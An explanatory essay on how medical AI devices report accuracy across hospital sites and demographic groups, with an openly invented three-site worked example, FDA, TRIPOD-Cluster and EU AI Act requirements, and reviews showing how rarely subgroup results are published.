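Reports can easily omit excluded cases. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes two imaginary phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more photographs as low quality. That app will probably look more accurate, because many of the photographs it rejects are actually difficult cases. The FDA suggests recalculating the score with every rejected case counted as an error. If an app rejects 100 of 1,000 photographs and is right about 90% of the rest, its accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. Doing this for each group would also show whether the app rejects some groups' photographs more often than others'.

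### A completed table

So far, the three-site example has included only case numbers and accuracies. The other figures below are invented to fit them. A finished model is tested at three sites that supplied no training data. It uses the same threshold at every site, and 5% of patients at each site are ill. The brackets contain 95% intervals, which assume that patients within a site are independent.

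| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Positive cases | 400 | 75 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% (94.5 to 95.5) | 85.0% (83.1 to 86.7) | 60.0% (55.6 to 64.2) |
| Sensitivity | 60% (55 to 65) | 72% (61 to 81) | 84% (65 to 94) |
| Specificity | 97% (96 to 97) | 86% (84 to 87) | 59% (54 to 63) |
| AUC | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.95) | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.93) | 0.80 (0.69 to 0.91) |

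The second table summarises the sites. The intervals around its averages apply to these three sites only.

| | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 91.8% (91.2 to 92.3) | 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93) |
| Within-site, weighted by pairs | Not applicable | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.95) |
| Macro-average | 80.0% (78.4 to 81.6) | 0.87 (0.83 to 0.91) |
| Between-site standard deviation, τ | 18 points | 0.06 |
| Prediction interval from these sites alone | 0% to 100% | 0 to 1 |
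| Prediction interval with τ = 0.055 from cardiovascular models | Not available | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| Lowest site | C | C |
| How often C stays lowest in resampling | Nearly always | About 90% |

A reader should look at the positive cases first. Since 95% of patients are healthy, a model that called everyone healthy would be 95% accurate at every site. This model matches that accuracy at site A and falls below it at B and C, but it is still more useful because it finds 315 of the 500 ill patients.

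At site C, 196 of the 200 errors are false alarms. Only about one alarm in ten is correct there, compared with one in two at A. Yet sensitivity is highest at C, which suggests that the model's scores run too high at that site and the shared threshold is too low for it. The pooled AUC is slightly below the within-site AUC, which fits this explanation. If scores follow bell curves, raising C's threshold so that it flags only 10% of healthy patients there would raise accuracy to about 88% but cut sensitivity from 84% to about 46%.

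The model may also rank patients worse at C, but this is less certain. The AUC there comes from 25 ill patients, and its interval overlaps most of B's. The within-site AUC of 0.93 doesn't settle the question, because site A supplies 96% of the pairs. A larger sample of ill patients from C would settle it.

Staff at a fourth hospital learn very little from these results. With only three sites, the multiplier from the t-distribution is 12.7, so the prediction interval covers every possible score. The report should include this interval, even though 0% to 100% looks absurd, because readers might otherwise treat the macro-average as a forecast. The borrowed τ gives a more useful range for the AUC, if this model varies across sites about as much as cardiovascular models do. On this evidence, site A could consider using the model, site C shouldn't use it at the current threshold, and any other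 hospital should test it on its own patients first.

### What the rules ask for

TRIPOD-Cluster, a 2023 reporting checklist, comes closest to covering differences between sites. Its 19 items apply to prediction models developed or tested on data from several studies, hospitals or practices (clusters). Its explanatory paper, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, notes that the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist did not cover the problems that such data raise. Under TRIPOD-Cluster, researchers should report in more detail how they found and prepared their data sources, and how much the model's parameters and performance differ between clusters.

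The paper illustrates these differences with a database of 11,022 patients with head injuries from 15 studies. Some of the trials had fewer deaths than others, possibly because they had excluded the most severely injured patients. A pooled result would not show this. The paper also calls randomly splitting one dataset a "weak and inefficient form of internal validation", because in a large dataset the two parts differ only by chance. Like Collins and colleagues, it favours internal-external cross-validation.

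TRIPOD-Cluster does not cover repeated measurements of the same patient, so researchers who test models like the Epic sepsis model need other guidance on that point.

The FDA draft covers what companies submit to sell a device in the United States. Under the draft, test data should generally come from more than one site, and from sites that supplied no development data. The FDA gives at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems as an example of what may be appropriate. Three sites can reveal that a model fails somewhere, but as the specimen shows, they can't establish how much its performance varies.

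The FDA also wants companies to set their analysis plan before the study begins, give confidence intervals, and account for repeated measurements of the same patient. A company that makes a specific claim about a group needs enough people in that group to support it statistically. Otherwise, it should try to include "reasonable numbers of patients" from each group, a phrase companies could interpret very differently. If demographic data are missing, the company should explain why, justify relying on the results without them, and describe how it has controlled the risk. The FDA says that telling users about seriously weak performance in some group may not be enough to control that risk.

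The FDA's guidance was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. The FDA had put it on its lower-priority B-list for the previous fiscal year. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, and companies can take other approaches.

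The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to include the overall expected accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the system will be used. Companies must also describe their test data, explain why their performance measures are appropriate, and include signed and dated test reports. But *Annex IV* does not mention confidence intervals, minimum group sizes or differences between sites. On the wording alone, a percentage from a group of twelve people, with no confidence interval, might meet the requirement. The documentation is also meant for regulators, so a hospital may never see it.

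These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### How far practice falls short

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age or race and ethnicity, but only 83 reported results for any such groups. Six of the 83 left out the group sizes, so 77 studies (14%) reported both. Only eight reported both for race and ethnicity.

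Walston and colleagues show how little an overall score guarantees. If a model's overall sensitivity is S and a group makes up a share x of the cases, the lowest sensitivity the group could have is:

1 − (1 − S) / x

With an overall sensitivity of 84% and a test set that is 47% women, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the cases, it could be zero. (Strictly, x should be the group's share of the ill patients, which may differ from its share of everyone tested.) The formula also works for accuracy. If the developer in the running example had published only the pooled accuracy of 91.8%, a reader could not have ruled out that the model was wrong about every patient at site C. These are worst cases and do not show what is likely. A table of results by group would make the calculation unnecessary.

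Many of the studies were also too small for a useful comparison. Walston and colleagues looked at 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software and estimated that 14 had too few patients to assess men and women separately. One of these had 3,047 patients, but only about 0.2% of them, or roughly six people, had tuberculosis.

The documents that regulators publish are often thinner than the journal articles. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the public summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023:

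| Information in the summary | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Number of test patients or cases | 46.7% |
| Site locations | 18.4% |
| Bias assessment (performance by group) | 8.7% |
| Demographic characteristics | 4.5% |

Among the summaries that gave the number of sites, the median was four, barely enough to estimate τ. Of the 60 devices with a bias assessment, 49 had results by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race and ethnicity.

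For *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 and found a reported clinical study for 505 of them. Information on sex subgroups was available for 28.7% of these studies, and on age subgroups for 23.2%. That information may be only the number of men and women tested, so the percentages don't show the share of devices with results by group.

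In *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) read the package inserts of 20 radiology products approved in Japan. None gave results by age, sex, ethnicity or site. Three gave results by scanner manufacturer. One of these was for a program that looks for lung nodules, which had the same sensitivity, 69%, on Siemens and Canon scanners but produced 2.9 false alarms per patient on Siemens and 1.3 on Canon. Other products may have similar differences that their inserts don't report, and a hospital would want to know about them before deciding how much radiologists' time to set aside. The review covered only the inserts, so some manufacturers may have published more elsewhere.

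It is unclear whether reporting is improving. Lin and colleagues found bias assessments for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared later. Walston and colleagues found no clear trend in journal articles. They estimated that the odds of reporting results by group rose 4% per year, with an interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Both findings can be right, since companies write the device summaries for a regulator that has been asking for this information, while researchers write articles for journals that may not require it.

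### Why results are left out, and what would help

Walston and colleagues write that a model can recognise sex and ethnicity from medical images without being trained to, and may rely on them in ways no radiologist would expect. Some researchers omit a breakdown by sex or ethnicity because they see no reason why either should affect the task, but the breakdown would test that assumption.

Missing attributes are harder to deal with. Hospitals may not record ethnicity, and patients are entitled not to disclose it. An evaluator can report these patients in a row labelled "unknown", which at least shows how much of the test set the breakdown leaves out. Walston and colleagues also suggest a second test on a public benchmark dataset that records the attribute and has enough people in each group. A gap there is a warning about the product, but it doesn't measure the gap at the hospital, where the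 patients and scanners differ.

Privacy also limits what a hospital can publish, because a table row with one or two ill patients might identify them. But a table by group needs only scores and counts, and letters can replace the hospitals' names. If a row still reveals too much, the evaluator can leave it out of the public table and give it to the regulator.

A report should include a group even when its numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. Ten studies that each include 14 ill members of a group have 140 between them, which is roughly enough for a useful estimate of sensitivity, but nobody can combine them unless every study prints its counts. A row with a very wide interval may therefore be more useful to later researchers than to the study's own readers.

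Walston and colleagues found no link between a manufacturer's sponsorship and reporting by group, although a company has an interest in not publishing a bad result for some group. The odds ratio was 1.01, with an interval of 0.49 to 1.92, so sponsorship could still halve the odds of such reporting or nearly double them. They put more weight on the cost of testing and on journals' preference for novel work, which discourages researchers from testing products already in use. They recommend that journals publish such tests whoever pays for them, and that hospitals share the work through networks of testing laboratories.

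A hospital can require a completed table before buying a device, and the company should already have most of the figures if it followed the FDA's draft. Regulators could go further by printing the table in the public summary of every device they clear. This would take little work when the company has already submitted the results, and it would make any missing results obvious.
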